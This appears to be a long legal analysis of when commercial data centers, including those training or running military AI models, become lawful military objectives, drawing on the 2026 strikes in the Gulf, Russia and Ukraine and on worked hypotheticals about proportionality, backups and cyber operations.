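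The IRGC described its early April attack in Bahrain as retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In July it instead cited the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant, as Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reports. Neither reason supports treating the data center as a military objective under Article 52(2), because neither concerns what it was doing for an enemy's armed forces.

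Iran might call the attacks reprisals, meaning unlawful acts that a belligerent commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law of armed conflict. The Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Iran has not joined it, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law contains an equally broad ban. Even without such a ban, a reprisal must be directed against the state that broke the law. Iran complained about American and Israeli conduct but hit a building in Bahrain.

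#### Permanent losses

Damage to a second zone in April took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September the company announced that it could not restore data and resources held only in that region or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that most customers had already moved, some by using backups and others by replacing what they could not reach.

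These losses do not affect whether the centers were military objectives on 1 March. The definition refers to the circumstances at the time, so a lawyer has to judge Iran's decision by the information Iran had or could have obtained then.

#### Tehran

On 5 March, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran. SMEX cites reports from civil society groups that one had links to the IRGC. According to Georgia Tech's article, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March.

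The test is the same as for the Amazon centers. A center that processed the IRGC's intelligence or helped command its missile units would be a military objective. But a link to the IRGC could be much less relevant, such as the IRGC owning the building. State ownership of a bank doesn't make its computers a military objective either, since the state also owns ministries, schools and hospitals. Moffet and Travers find too little information to decide whether the attackers committed war crimes in Tehran.

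Data centers have come under attack in the war with Iran and, according to *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026), also in Russia and Ukraine.

### A contract with the army is not enough

Amazon is one of four companies that supply the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud program. The others are Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The US military also uses Anthropic's Claude models, which run partly on Amazon's cloud, and reportedly kept using them during the war with Iran.

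None of this shows that the three centers in the Gulf did military work. The definition applies to objects, so a particular building must itself contribute to military action to be a military objective. According to Moffet and Travers, Amazon has more than 900 data centers in over 50 countries. If its contract with the Pentagon were enough, an enemy of the United States could treat all of them as military objectives, including centers that only stream films.

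The available facts don't settle whether the US military used the Gulf centers. American rules require cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorizes an exception, and Just Security knows of no exception for the Gulf. But distance delays data, so an army that needs quick answers from an AI model has a reason to run it nearby. Just Security therefore thinks that if the US military used these centers at all, it was more likely running AI there than storing data. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. The armed forces of the UAE, Bahrain or Israel might also have used the centers, but there is no public evidence that they did.

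A contract can still be useful evidence if it identifies the site. The Intercept reports that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, served by data centers in Des Moines and northern Virginia, and that Oracle runs Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. An enemy of the United States could easily show that those centers are military objectives.

Tasnim's list falls well short of this. Euronews, quoted by SMEX, found that most of the sites were listed because they helped develop AI or coordinated cloud services in the Middle East. Before attacking any site, Iran would need evidence of who is using its servers, because knowing which company owns them isn't enough.

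### How lawyers read the Gulf strikes

According to Just Security, if no armed forces were using the Amazon centers and none was almost certain to use them in future, Iran unlawfully attacked civilian objects. If armed forces of Iran's enemies relied on the centers for operations in the region, the centers were military objectives, though Iran still had to consider harm to civilians. Klonowska and Schmitt find too little public information to tell which was the case.

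Moffet and Travers, writing for Opinio Juris, go further and call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They see no indication that the centers supported military AI or would do so later. Even if the centers did support it, they think an attack might have been indiscriminate, because a drone cannot single out the military servers in a shared building.

The lack of public evidence doesn't quite support a finding of war crimes. Ordering an attack on a civilian object is a war crime only if the attack is intentional, which usually means that the person giving the order knows the object is civilian. Iran's commanders might have had unpublished intelligence or sincerely believed a bad report. Iran could then have violated international law without any of them committing a crime. Moffet and Travers would have a stronger case if it emerged that the commanders knew of no military use and chose the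 centers for their economic value.

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI, calls it very unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli military software was running in the data centers it struck. It suggests other motives, including frightening investors away from the Gulf and disrupting daily life. A data center can be a military objective even if the attacker also has other motives for striking it, but economic damage alone does not make it one.

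SMEX says data centers should not be lawful targets at all. This is easy to defend as a proposal for new law or policy, since banks, hospitals and schools increasingly depend on them. But Article 52(2) does not exempt data centers, and SMEX partly concedes this by urging governments and companies to separate civilian from military computing so that data centers "do not become lawful targets".

The scholars The Intercept interviewed stay closer to the definition. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague says whether a data center is a military objective depends on what "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is doing for a party to the conflict. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, says an enemy may target a center that works solely or mainly for the military, and counts centers that support the Pentagon's cloud program among these.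 This is consistent with Just Security's view of contracts, as long as the center itself does the Pentagon's work.

### The rule on doubt

An attacker will often be unsure what a data center does. Article 52(3) of the Protocol deals with objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt about whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. A commercial data center normally serves civilians, so the presumption covers it.

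Some governments have explained how they treat computers whose status is in doubt. France presumes that a normally civilian object is civilian, and says this departs from the Tallinn Manual, which it reads as letting an attacker resolve the doubt through a careful assessment. Germany requires a careful assessment first, and presumes that the object has no military use if substantive doubts remain. The American manual now also tells commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Just Security describes the presumption as the prevailing view, so the presumption may have slightly less support as customary law than the definition of a military objective.

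Before attacking, a commander must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) concludes that nobody may strike first and find out afterwards what the building was for. State television said Iran attacked the centers "to identify the role" they played. If that was really the reason, Iran admitted to striking before it knew, but the phrase may be a clumsy translation or propaganda. The claim that the centers hosted war simulations would be a proper reason to attack them if Iran had evidence for it.

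#### How much certainty an attacker needs

No rule sets a percentage for how certain an attacker must be that a data center is a military objective. Just Security treats certainty as a matter of degree and would weigh the target's value, the chance that the attack will work, the remaining doubt and the civilian harm if the attacker is wrong. A commander might therefore act on less information against a remote server building that seems to be guiding missiles toward a city than against a center that probably handles army paperwork and is known to run a hospital's records system.

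Cloud computing makes it hard to be certain what a data center is used for. Providers don't publish which customers use which building, and their software moves work between buildings to save time or balance the load. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, even the providers may not know what a given center supports. Buzatu argues that lawyers shouldn't ignore military work just because civilians use the same center, since they would overlook a real contribution to the war. But she also rejects treating every center that might do such work as military, because that would abolish the presumption of civilian use.

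Suppose State A intercepts messages from State B's artillery to a cloud region with three data centers. State A knows that one of them runs a targeting program, but not which one. Each center is more likely to be civilian than military. State A would have to investigate further, and if it were still in doubt, it could not lawfully bomb all three to be sure of hitting the right one.

The answer changes if State A learns that the provider has arranged for the other two centers to take over the artillery's work if the first fails. All three then have a military function, the first through its present use and the other two through their purpose as reserves, so State A no longer needs to know which center is handling the messages at a given moment. Backup arrangements that make cloud services reliable for an army can therefore bring more data centers within the definition of a military objective.

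On the public evidence, Iran probably did not have enough information on 1 March to treat the data centers as military objectives. If RUSI is right that Iran did not know of any military work at the centers, it should have presumed that they were civilian. Even if later evidence proved that an American unit had been using one of them, Iran would still have failed to verify its target.

### Training a model and running one

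A company trains a model once or a few times and may then run it for years. Each running copy needs far fewer chips than the training did, and the copies can be in many places. Training and running a model can both help an army, but at different times, and the definition of a military objective depends heavily on timing.

Consider four private data centers in State B during its war with State A.

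#### A center that runs targeting software

State B's army sends drone video to the first center, where a model marks likely vehicles and gun positions. Officers then decide which to attack. The center contributes to military action through its use, and State A would gain a definite advantage by stopping the center's work unless State B could replace it almost at once. It doesn't matter that a private company owns the center or that the company first developed the model to count cars in parking lots.

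If the building also serves shops and hospitals, most lawyers would still treat all of it as a military objective, but State A would have to consider the harm to civilian users. The center loses this status when the army moves its software elsewhere and has no plan to return. State A must therefore rely on current information, and a month-old report may not be enough when a company can move the software in an afternoon.

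#### A center that is training a military model

The second center is training a model to recognize State B's enemies in drone video. The army can't use the model yet, so the center contributes nothing to today's fighting. The same is true of a factory whose shells will reach the front next month, and lawyers have long accepted that arms factories are military objectives. A list of military objectives the ICRC proposed in 1956 also included research centers that develop weapons.

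Kalpouzos told The Intercept that a center could become targetable if it is training a language model that an army uses in its operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects. This is the easiest training case because the army already depends on the model and each update helps it fight. Just Security also treats training and updating military AI as uses that can make a center a military objective.

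A first training run is harder to judge because it may fail or finish too late to affect the war. Suppose the model will be ready in two months and State B plans an offensive in three. If State A destroys the cluster and State B needs six months to find another, State B's army will have to attack without the model, which is a definite advantage for State A. If the model is two years from completion and the states are close to a ceasefire, the advantage is speculative. The American manual's view that an advantage need not be immediate helps State A when the advantage is months away, but an advantage that depends on a guess about a future war is still not definite.

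State A also has to consider what it would destroy. If the company keeps saved versions of the model elsewhere and can rent an equivalent cluster next week, the army loses about a week. But large clusters are scarce, so replacing one could take much longer. Destroying a training center may therefore give State A a larger advantage than destroying a center that runs the finished model, because another site could take over that work the same day.

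#### A center that trained a military model in the past

The third center trained the army's current model last year and now trains models that design medicines. Just Security states that past training is not enough to make a data center a military objective. The army already has the weights and runs them elsewhere, so it would lose nothing if State A destroyed the building.

The Intercept gives the example of an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana. Anthropic used 500,000 chips there to help build Claude, which the US military reportedly used to speed up its airstrikes on Iran. Kalpouzos says a data center's status depends on the facts at the moment of attack, not on its past use. The Indiana center would therefore not be a military objective merely because Claude was partly built there, however important Claude was to the airstrikes.

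The result would differ if the third center held the only copy of the weights, because it would still be contributing through its use as a store. It would also differ if State B's army had booked the center to train the next version, because the center would then be contributing through its purpose. State A would need evidence of one or the other. It could not assume that a company that once trained a model for the army would do so again, just as it could not bomb a refrigerator factory merely because the factory once made shells and might be converted back.

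#### A center that trains a general model

The fourth center is training a model to write software, translate and analyze images for the public. State B's army has not ordered the model but may adopt it later. State A can rely only on the center's purpose to call it a military objective, since the center has no military use now.

Sources differ on how certain future military use must be for a data center to qualify by its purpose. France refers to "foreseeable" military use of networks, which could cover a great deal, since an army will foreseeably try any capable new model. Just Security requires the future military use to be almost certain. Moffet and Travers give the example of a center with an explicit contract to host future military AI. The stricter readings fit the rule on doubt better, because if foreseeability were enough, hardly any large training cluster in a country at war would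 be civilian.

State A must also consider the building's future use separately from the model's. Suppose the army will almost certainly adopt the model, but only after training ends, and will run it on its own servers, so the training center will never host military software. State A's best argument is then that the center, like the second one, is already producing something for the army. That argument becomes convincing if the army commits to the model during training, for instance by paying for a version that plans air raids. If the army decides only after the company has finished and delivered the weights, the fourth center is in the same position as the third, and State A gains nothing by destroying it.

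## Attacks meant to set back an enemy's AI in general

Suppose State A, at war with State B, bombs all ten of State B's large AI clusters. It has no evidence that State B's army uses any of them or plans to. It reasons that armies and economies increasingly depend on AI, so State B will be weaker in a year or two if its companies can't train new models. State A therefore has to argue that holding back an entire industry offers a "definite military advantage", which is one of the two conditions for a military objective. Lawyers have had a similar argument about cotton and oil.

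### Objects that sustain the war effort

The United States reads the definition of a military objective broadly. Its *Law of War Manual* includes objects that contribute effectively to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", even if they do not support any specific military operation. American lawyers trace this view to the Civil War, when Union forces destroyed Confederate cotton because the Confederacy sold it abroad to pay for weapons. The usual modern example is oil for export.

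Most states and scholars, including Schmitt, reject this reading. They accept that a contribution can be indirect, so a warehouse that forwards parts to a drone factory may qualify. But they consider the link between government revenue and military action too weak, because nearly every business in a country at war pays taxes. The military effect of destroying a source of revenue is also uncertain, since it depends on markets, budgets and procurement decisions.

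Suppose State B's AI companies pay $2 billion a year in tax, and State B spends $100 billion a year on the war. If the bombing ends those payments, State B could cut its army's budget, but it could also borrow the money, raise another tax or close some schools. Even if the army lost the full $2 billion, that would be 2 percent of war spending, and State A could not say which units would fight less well, so the advantage would be hard to call definite.

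The American view helps State A less than it might expect. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026), Casey Biggerstaff, who teaches law at West Point, explains that the United States does not treat everything that earns money as a military objective. He quotes a former Pentagon general counsel, who said that each additional link between an object and military action generally makes the advantage of attacking it less certain. There may be many links between a commercial AI model and the front. State A would have a better case for attacking a cluster whose models run State B's weapons factories, but it might not need the American view for that, because most lawyers already accept that arms production contributes to military action.

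State A might argue instead that economic losses will push State B to negotiate. A claims commission gave this argument some support when it ruled on Ethiopia's bombing of an Eritrean power station. It wrote that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Schmitt objects that this reading takes the word "military" out of "military advantage". The objection seems right, because an attacker could otherwise justify bombing almost anything the enemy's population would hate to lose.

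### Refineries and export terminals

On 16 and 18 June 2026, Ukrainian drones hit a Moscow refinery that supplies about a third of the fuel for the capital and its region. By early July, Ukraine had carried out at least 40 strikes on similar Russian installations that year, according to news reports. Ukraine's ambassador told the Security Council that a refinery producing fuel for tanks, combat aircraft and missile carriers was not a civilian object. If the refinery supplied the army, that use made it a military objective on either view, regardless of what it also earned for the Russian state.

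Lawyers disagree more about attacks on oil that Russia sells abroad. The head of Ukraine's security service has said that oil extraction and refining account for around 90 percent of Russia's defense budget, more than half of that from exports. Two Baltic ports, Ust-Luga and Primorsk, reportedly handled nearly half of those exports. On the majority view, a terminal that only earns money is a civilian object, however much it earns.

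Biggerstaff is more open to attacks on such terminals. He argues that the more an army depends on one source of income, the more likely an attacker can trace money from a particular installation to military operations. But he thinks an attack based solely on a terminal's importance to the Russian economy would probably be unlawful, and he finds too little public information to judge Ukraine's strikes on export facilities. Even on his approach, attacking State B's AI clusters would be hard to justify, because they pay for only a small part of the war.

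Another of Biggerstaff's arguments applies better to AI. As Ukraine destroys the refineries that supply Russia's army, the army becomes more likely to turn to the remaining ones, which may then be military objectives because of their purpose. Commercial clusters could become military objectives in the same way. If State A destroys the computers that State B's army uses, the army will look for others, and it can move software faster than fuel. State A would still need reliable evidence about which clusters the army would turn to.

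The late Yoram Dinstein, a leading scholar of the law of war, went further and argued that oil is so vital to modern warfare that oil installations are military by nature. An attacker would then not have to prove that the army used a particular refinery. Someone could argue the same about computing power, but most lawyers reject the argument even for oil, which armies use as fuel, and are unlikely to accept it for chips that mostly serve civilians.

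### Warehouses and the company that owns them

On the night of 17 July 2026, Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, killing eight employees and injuring more than 70. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the warehouses supplied "sanctioned components for drone production and navigation equipment". Schmitt concluded that, if this was true, the warehouses were contributing to Russia's military action through their use. A warehouse contributes in this way if it regularly sends components to the army, but not if it only stocks ordinary electronics that the army might someday buy.

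By late August, Ukraine had struck more than twenty Wildberries warehouses, and its justification had changed. Zelensky called the campaign "long-range sanctions" and reportedly defended it on the ground that Wildberries lets people sell military goods. In *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Davit Khachatryan objects that although governments can impose sanctions on a company, an attacker has to show that each building is a military objective. Wildberries reportedly has about 200 large facilities, linked by a common owner. Lawyers may sometimes assess the parts of an air defense network together, but only because they perform a military function together.

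Evidence about some warehouses may help a commander assess another, though Khachatryan would require a lot of it for such a large network. He also notes that Wildberries is a marketplace, where independent sellers offer drone parts and body armor to anyone. Ukraine has not alleged that the Russian state buys equipment through the warehouses. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence said it had disrupted the company's payments and customer service, which have nothing to do with drone parts. Khachatryan infers that Ukraine was attacking the company as a whole. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Ukraine could have wanted to hurt the company while also having unpublished evidence about each warehouse.

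Wildberries also matters to the Russian budget. When Poland sanctioned the company in 2022, it described Wildberries as Russia's largest taxpayer. Khachatryan argues that Ukraine has put the American view into practice without invoking it. Even American lawyers might hesitate here, because a retailer's taxes are harder to link to the fighting than oil exports that pay for much of an army. Ukraine also has an interest in a strict rule. According to Meduza's *A legitimate target or a war crime?*, Ukrainian prosecutors called Russian strikes on Nova Poshta, a delivery company in Ukraine, war crimes.

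The same rule would apply if a single company owned all ten of State B's clusters. If State A proved that one cluster ran the army's targeting software, it could treat that cluster as a military objective, but it would have proved nothing about the other nine.

### The data center strikes of autumn 2026

Russia struck first. On 18 September, Sputnik's *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), an article from Russian state media, reported an overnight attack on the De Novo data center in Kyiv. A strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. On 25 September, Russia hit a data center belonging to Datagroup, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. The next day, Russia hit a Cosmonova center, which had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia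 keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). By 8 October, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies.

Ukraine then hit five Russian data centers in eleven days:

| Date | Place | Owner or user | What was there | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | Two of the company's three supercomputers | Complete shutdown |
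| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Cloud infrastructure | Several modules out of action |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | The third supercomputer | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sberbank | Data center and AI hub | Damage undisclosed |
| 18 October | St. Petersburg | VKontakte | Data center for the social network | Damage undisclosed |

Yandex is Russia's largest technology company and Sberbank its largest bank. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that Yandex had practised for an accident at one of its six data centers, but not for losing three in four days. Its cloud service had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026. Russians had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and payments, and arbitration courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by the university research group DIESL, reports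 that airport websites and glucose monitors were also affected. DIESL explains that Russia is more exposed than Ukraine because Russian policy and Western sanctions have concentrated the country's systems at home, whereas Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022.

The strikes may also have set back Russian AI. Yandex used the two Sasovo supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, to train neural networks. The third, Galushkin, was among the most powerful in Russia. Yandex had not disclosed whether any of the three was damaged, according to Antoniuk (2026), *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. Most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, said the damage "effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race".

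#### What the two governments said

The Russian defense ministry said that two of the companies it had hit, Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, had provided fast internet to the Ukrainian army, and that Ukrainian soldiers were now having an involuntary "digital detox", according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). The ministry also claimed that the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's forces.

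These claims are legally relevant because they concern what the centers were doing for an army. Processing intelligence would clearly be an effective contribution to military action. Providing internet access would also qualify if troops used it to command units or guide drones, but it would be a weaker reason to strike if soldiers were ordinary customers watching films off duty. Russia would also need evidence of military use for each center. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reports that many people see the Russian strikes as part of a campaign to destroy Ukraine's economy and pressure its population. If Russia chose the centers for that reason and had no evidence of military use, the strikes were unlawful.

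Ukraine gave a different kind of reason for the Sasovo strike. "We always respond in kind," Zelensky told reporters afterward, adding that Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers and was still doing so. He said he couldn't give all the details, and he did not publicly claim at that point that Yandex was helping the Russian army.

The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool plant that also works for defense companies. On the day of the attack, it was unclear which of the two Ukraine had meant to hit. Zelensky's statement and the four later strikes make it unlikely that the drones were aimed at the plant and hit the data center by mistake. Even if the plant was a military objective, the data center's location beside it does not make the data center one too, because it is a separate object with a different function.

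### Whether a setback to Russian AI is a military advantage

Ukraine could make a serious argument about the supercomputers. Sanctions have made it difficult for Yandex to modernize them. Yandex's Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but later fell to between 101st and 200th. If the drones destroyed machines that Yandex could not easily replace, even by renting another cluster, Russia might have less capacity to train AI for years.

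But to show that a lasting loss is also a military one, Ukraine would have to connect these particular machines to the Russian army, for example with evidence that Yandex was using them to train a model for drones. Otherwise, Ukraine could say only that Russia will have weaker AI and that its army may suffer at some point, which is too speculative to be a definite advantage.

The American view would not obviously change the result. Yandex's taxi and food delivery apps help the Russian economy, and the company pays taxes, but it would be difficult to trace either contribution to particular military operations. DIESL estimates that only about 5 percent of Russian public-sector internet domains appear to depend directly on Yandex. This is imperfect evidence, since an army can use servers unconnected to a public website, but it doesn't suggest that the Russian state relies heavily on the company.

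Ukraine's wider strategy raises the same problem. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the attacks as a new phase of an air campaign that increasingly aims to undermine Russia's economy. The strategist Phillips O'Brien predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that governments will from now on treat data centers as effective and legitimate strategic targets. He may be right about what governments will do, but strategic value does not satisfy the legal test. Russia's own justification supports the existing rule because it relied on military use.

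Milanovic and Schmitt discuss the Russian and Ukrainian justifications in their article of 29 October, which examines four major legal questions about the attacks. Коледа (2026) gives a Russian account of the article in *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России*, published by ANNA News, a partisan outlet. According to this account, Milanovic and Schmitt conclude that Ukraine's strikes may violate the law of armed conflict because Ukraine has not presented confirmation that the centers had a military use. The headline drops the "may" and states that Ukraine is breaking international law. That goes too far, because a government can have good intelligence that it does not publish.

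On the public evidence, the strikes on Yandex look more like attacks on Russia's economy than on military objectives. The same doubt applies to many of the Russian strikes. Schmitt had written in July that Russia appeared to have stopped even pretending to limit its attacks to military targets.

### "We respond in kind"

Zelensky's explanation resembles a claim of belligerent reprisal, the same justification that Iran might offer for its strikes in the Gulf. A reprisal must aim to make the enemy obey the law again, so revenge doesn't qualify. Even where treaties leave room for reprisals, the conditions are strict:

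- The victim state must first demand that the enemy stop, try other means and give a warning.
- A very senior authority must approve the reprisal.
- The reprisal must be proportionate to the enemy's violation.
- Only the victim state may carry it out, and only against the state responsible.

The United States disputes that customary international law prohibits all reprisals against civilian objects, but it would still have to meet these conditions. In July 2026, President Trump threatened to destroy an Iranian bridge or power plant each time Iran shot at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Schmitt reads this as a threat of reprisal and considers it unlawful unless the targets were military objectives, partly because the United States was not the victim.

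Russia and Ukraine have both joined the Protocol, and under Article 52(1) civilian objects "shall not be the object of attack or of reprisals". Ukraine therefore could not justify striking a civilian data center as a reprisal, even if Russia had broken the law first and Ukraine had met every condition for reprisals. Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way* reports that Zelensky had promised responses in kind since May. Those promises might count as a warning, but giving a warning does not lift the treaty's ban. Britain reserved a limited right to take such reprisals when it joined the Protocol in 1998, but neither Russia nor Ukraine made a similar reservation.

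The ban protects people who did not commit the original violation, such as a Russian who needs an online glucose monitor and had no part in the decision to bomb a data center in Kyiv. Reprisals can also prolong the violence, because each government may regard its own attack as a response to the enemy's crime. Russia could cite the Yandex strikes as a reason to hit more Ukrainian data centers, and Ukraine could then retaliate. For these reasons, a state has to obey the rules protecting civilians even when its enemy does not.

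Many people find this unfair, especially when their own side is the victim of aggression. In Meduza's *This isn’t about fairness, it’s about survival* (2026), a reader in Kyiv named Anastasia defends the attacks on Russian warehouses by arguing that once Russia hits a kind of target, "that same kind of target becomes legitimate". She says this is a matter of fairness, not legality, and she is right to separate the two, because the Protocol rejects this reasoning. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the International Committee of the Red Cross likewise says that the parts of energy systems that provide essential services to civilians are in principle civilian objects, protected from both direct attack and reprisals.

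If the Yandex centers were military objectives, Ukraine could attack them whether or not Russia had struck Ukrainian data centers, subject to the rules that protect civilians nearby. A center that was training targeting models for the Russian army would be a lawful target, for example, and a wish to retaliate would not make the attack unlawful. Zelensky's remark therefore doesn't prove that Ukraine broke the law, since he may have had military reasons among the details he withheld. But the reason he gave cannot justify the strikes.

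## Mixed-use facilities: proportionality, precautions and the status of data

Suppose State A is at war with State B, where a data center runs targeting software for the army and also serves banks and hospitals. The army's use makes the data center a military objective, so State A may in principle attack it. Lawyers often call such a place a dual-use object, but under the law of armed conflict an object is either civilian or a military objective, and the amount of civilian use doesn't affect its classification. As Schmitt notes, a power plant that supplies a command post is a military objective even if nearly all its electricity goes to civilians.

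State A must still comply with two rules of customary law, which bind all states. The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No formula defines "excessive". The rule on precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. This includes verifying the target, choosing a suitable weapon and time, and warning civilians if circumstances permit. A warning would let the hospitals copy their records, but it would also let the army move its software, so State A could often argue that circumstances do not permit one.

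### Whether the civilian servers count

Lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to the civilian parts of a military objective. Just Security explains that the United States and Israel treat the whole object as military if an attacker cannot hit part of it without damaging the rest. On their view, State A can ignore the loss of the banks' and hospitals' servers. On the ICRC's view, State A must weigh that loss and try to reduce it, at least for servers it can identify as purely civilian.

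The ICRC's view seems better, because a bank loses just as much whether its server is in the same hall as the army's or in the building next door. Under the American and Israeli view, that loss counts in the proportionality assessment only if the server is next door. This view is easier to apply, since an attacker seldom knows who uses which server, but the ICRC's view already allows for that by covering only the servers an attacker can identify.

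The Lieber Institute's advice to analyze a data center component by component resolves some cases. If a campus has six separate halls and the army uses one, only that hall is a military objective. If the army uses only part of a hall, most lawyers treat the whole hall as the objective. Schmitt and a minority of others think the rest of the hall remains civilian if an attacker can identify and strike only the part in military use. A bomb can rarely do this in a server hall, because fire, power cuts and water from firefighting spread the damage. The component approach also helps less when equipment is shared. A cooling plant that serves both the army's and the hospitals' servers is itself in military use, so State A may aim at it even though both sets of servers will stop.

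On either view, State A must count foreseeable indirect harm to people. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* gives the example of intensive-care patients who die because a cyber operation cuts off their hospital's electricity. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States are among the states that accept that such harm counts. Mere inconvenience does not count, so according to Just Security, Dubai residents' trouble reaching their bank data would matter only if it led to physical consequences, such as severe hunger. It is unsettled whether an attacker must count a civilian system that stops working without physically harming anyone.

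Attacks on data centers could also harm people through pollution, because many data centers are in populated areas. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October 2026, but finds that the pollution risks to people nearby are still poorly understood.

### The same strike with and without backups

Suppose State A plans to bomb a server hall at night, when it expects nobody to be inside. The hall contains 100 servers for the army's targeting software and 900 civilian servers worth $40 million, including some that hold hospital records. If the army and the hospitals both have backups, they can resume work at another site within an hour. If neither has a backup, the army loses its software for three weeks and the hospitals lose their records. In that case, State A expects five patients to die because doctors no longer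 know their allergies and medication.

| | Both have backups | Neither has a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Military gain | One hour without targeting software | Three weeks without it |
| Expected patient deaths | None | Five |
| Civilian servers lost | $40 million | $40 million |
| Harm that counts for the United States and Israel | Almost none | Five deaths |
| Harm that counts for the ICRC | The servers | Five deaths and the servers |

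Without backups, both the military gain and the civilian loss are large. Three weeks without targeting software might cripple an offensive, and if so, five deaths would probably not be excessive on either view. The deaths would probably be excessive if State B's army barely used the software.

Backups reduce both the civilian harm and the military advantage, but not equally. They save the hospitals' records and the patients, but the bomb still destroys $40 million of civilian equipment, and State A gains only an hour. On the ICRC's view, the strike may be harder to justify when everyone has backups, unless State A needs that particular hour for an assault. On the American and Israeli view, almost none of this civilian harm counts, so even a small gain would be proportionate. State A would still have to show that one hour is a definite military advantage. The Lieber Institute suggests that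 destroying a server may not offer such an advantage if the army stores the same information elsewhere.

UNIDIR would disregard backups when assessing whether an attack offers any military advantage. If State A also disregarded them when assessing proportionality, it would count three weeks of disruption when it expected only one hour, and could then justify far more civilian harm than one hour of disruption supports.

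The army and the hospitals may also differ in how well they have prepared. If only the army has a backup, the attack gains State A an hour and kills five people, so the harm is very likely excessive on both views. If only the hospitals have one, the attack gains State A three weeks and destroys some servers, so it is probably lawful on both. A hospital that copies its records to another site therefore protects its patients but also makes an attack on the building easier to justify.

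State A may not know which services depend on the building. It isn't responsible for harm it could not have foreseen, but it can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to investigate.

### When State A must choose malware over a bomb

Suppose State A's hackers already have access to the site that has no backups, and can lock the army out of its software for three weeks without touching the hospitals' records. State A would gain as much as from bombing the hall, without the expected deaths. The duty to take precautions protects the patients, so State A must use the hackers instead of bombing, whichever view it takes of the civilian servers.

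If the hospitals have backups and only the servers are at risk, the ICRC's approach still requires State A to use the hackers if feasible, because this spares civilian property. Just Security adds that State A would have to strike only the part of the building with the military servers if it could. Under the American and Israeli approach, State A may instead bomb the whole hall.

State A doesn't have to choose malware if it has no access to the network, or if the malware would stop the software for only a day when its troops need three weeks. State A might also want to save its secret access for a more important operation, but whether that makes malware infeasible is less clear, especially if the alternative is a bomb that kills patients. Malware can also be more harmful than the alternative if it is likely to spread to other hospitals through the provider's network.

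### When a cyber operation is an attack

The proportionality rule and most of the rules on precautions apply only to attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Bombing a facility plainly qualifies, and so does using malware, under Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual, if it will foreseeably cause injury or damage. Most of the Manual's experts count having to replace physical parts as damage.

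Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found that 24 states had mentioned the notion of attack in their national positions. Six seemed to require physical harm, twelve took a wider view, and six left the question open or did not elaborate.

Israel has made the most detailed case for requiring physical damage. In a position reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, it argues that lawyers have never considered jamming, propaganda or economic sanctions to be attacks. It concludes that a loss of functionality is not enough by itself, though such a loss matters if it leads to physical damage. Israel's example is shutting down the power at a military airfield so that an aircraft crashes.

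The ICRC considers any operation designed to disable a computer or network to be an attack. CCDCOE lists France, Germany and Japan among the states that do not require physical damage for an attack. One of the broadest positions that Biggio and Kastelic quote covers systems that no longer provide their service, "whether temporarily or permanently, reversibly or not". CCDCOE places New Zealand among the states with a wider definition, but Biggio and Kastelic read its reference to lost functionality as covering only permanent and irreversible losses.

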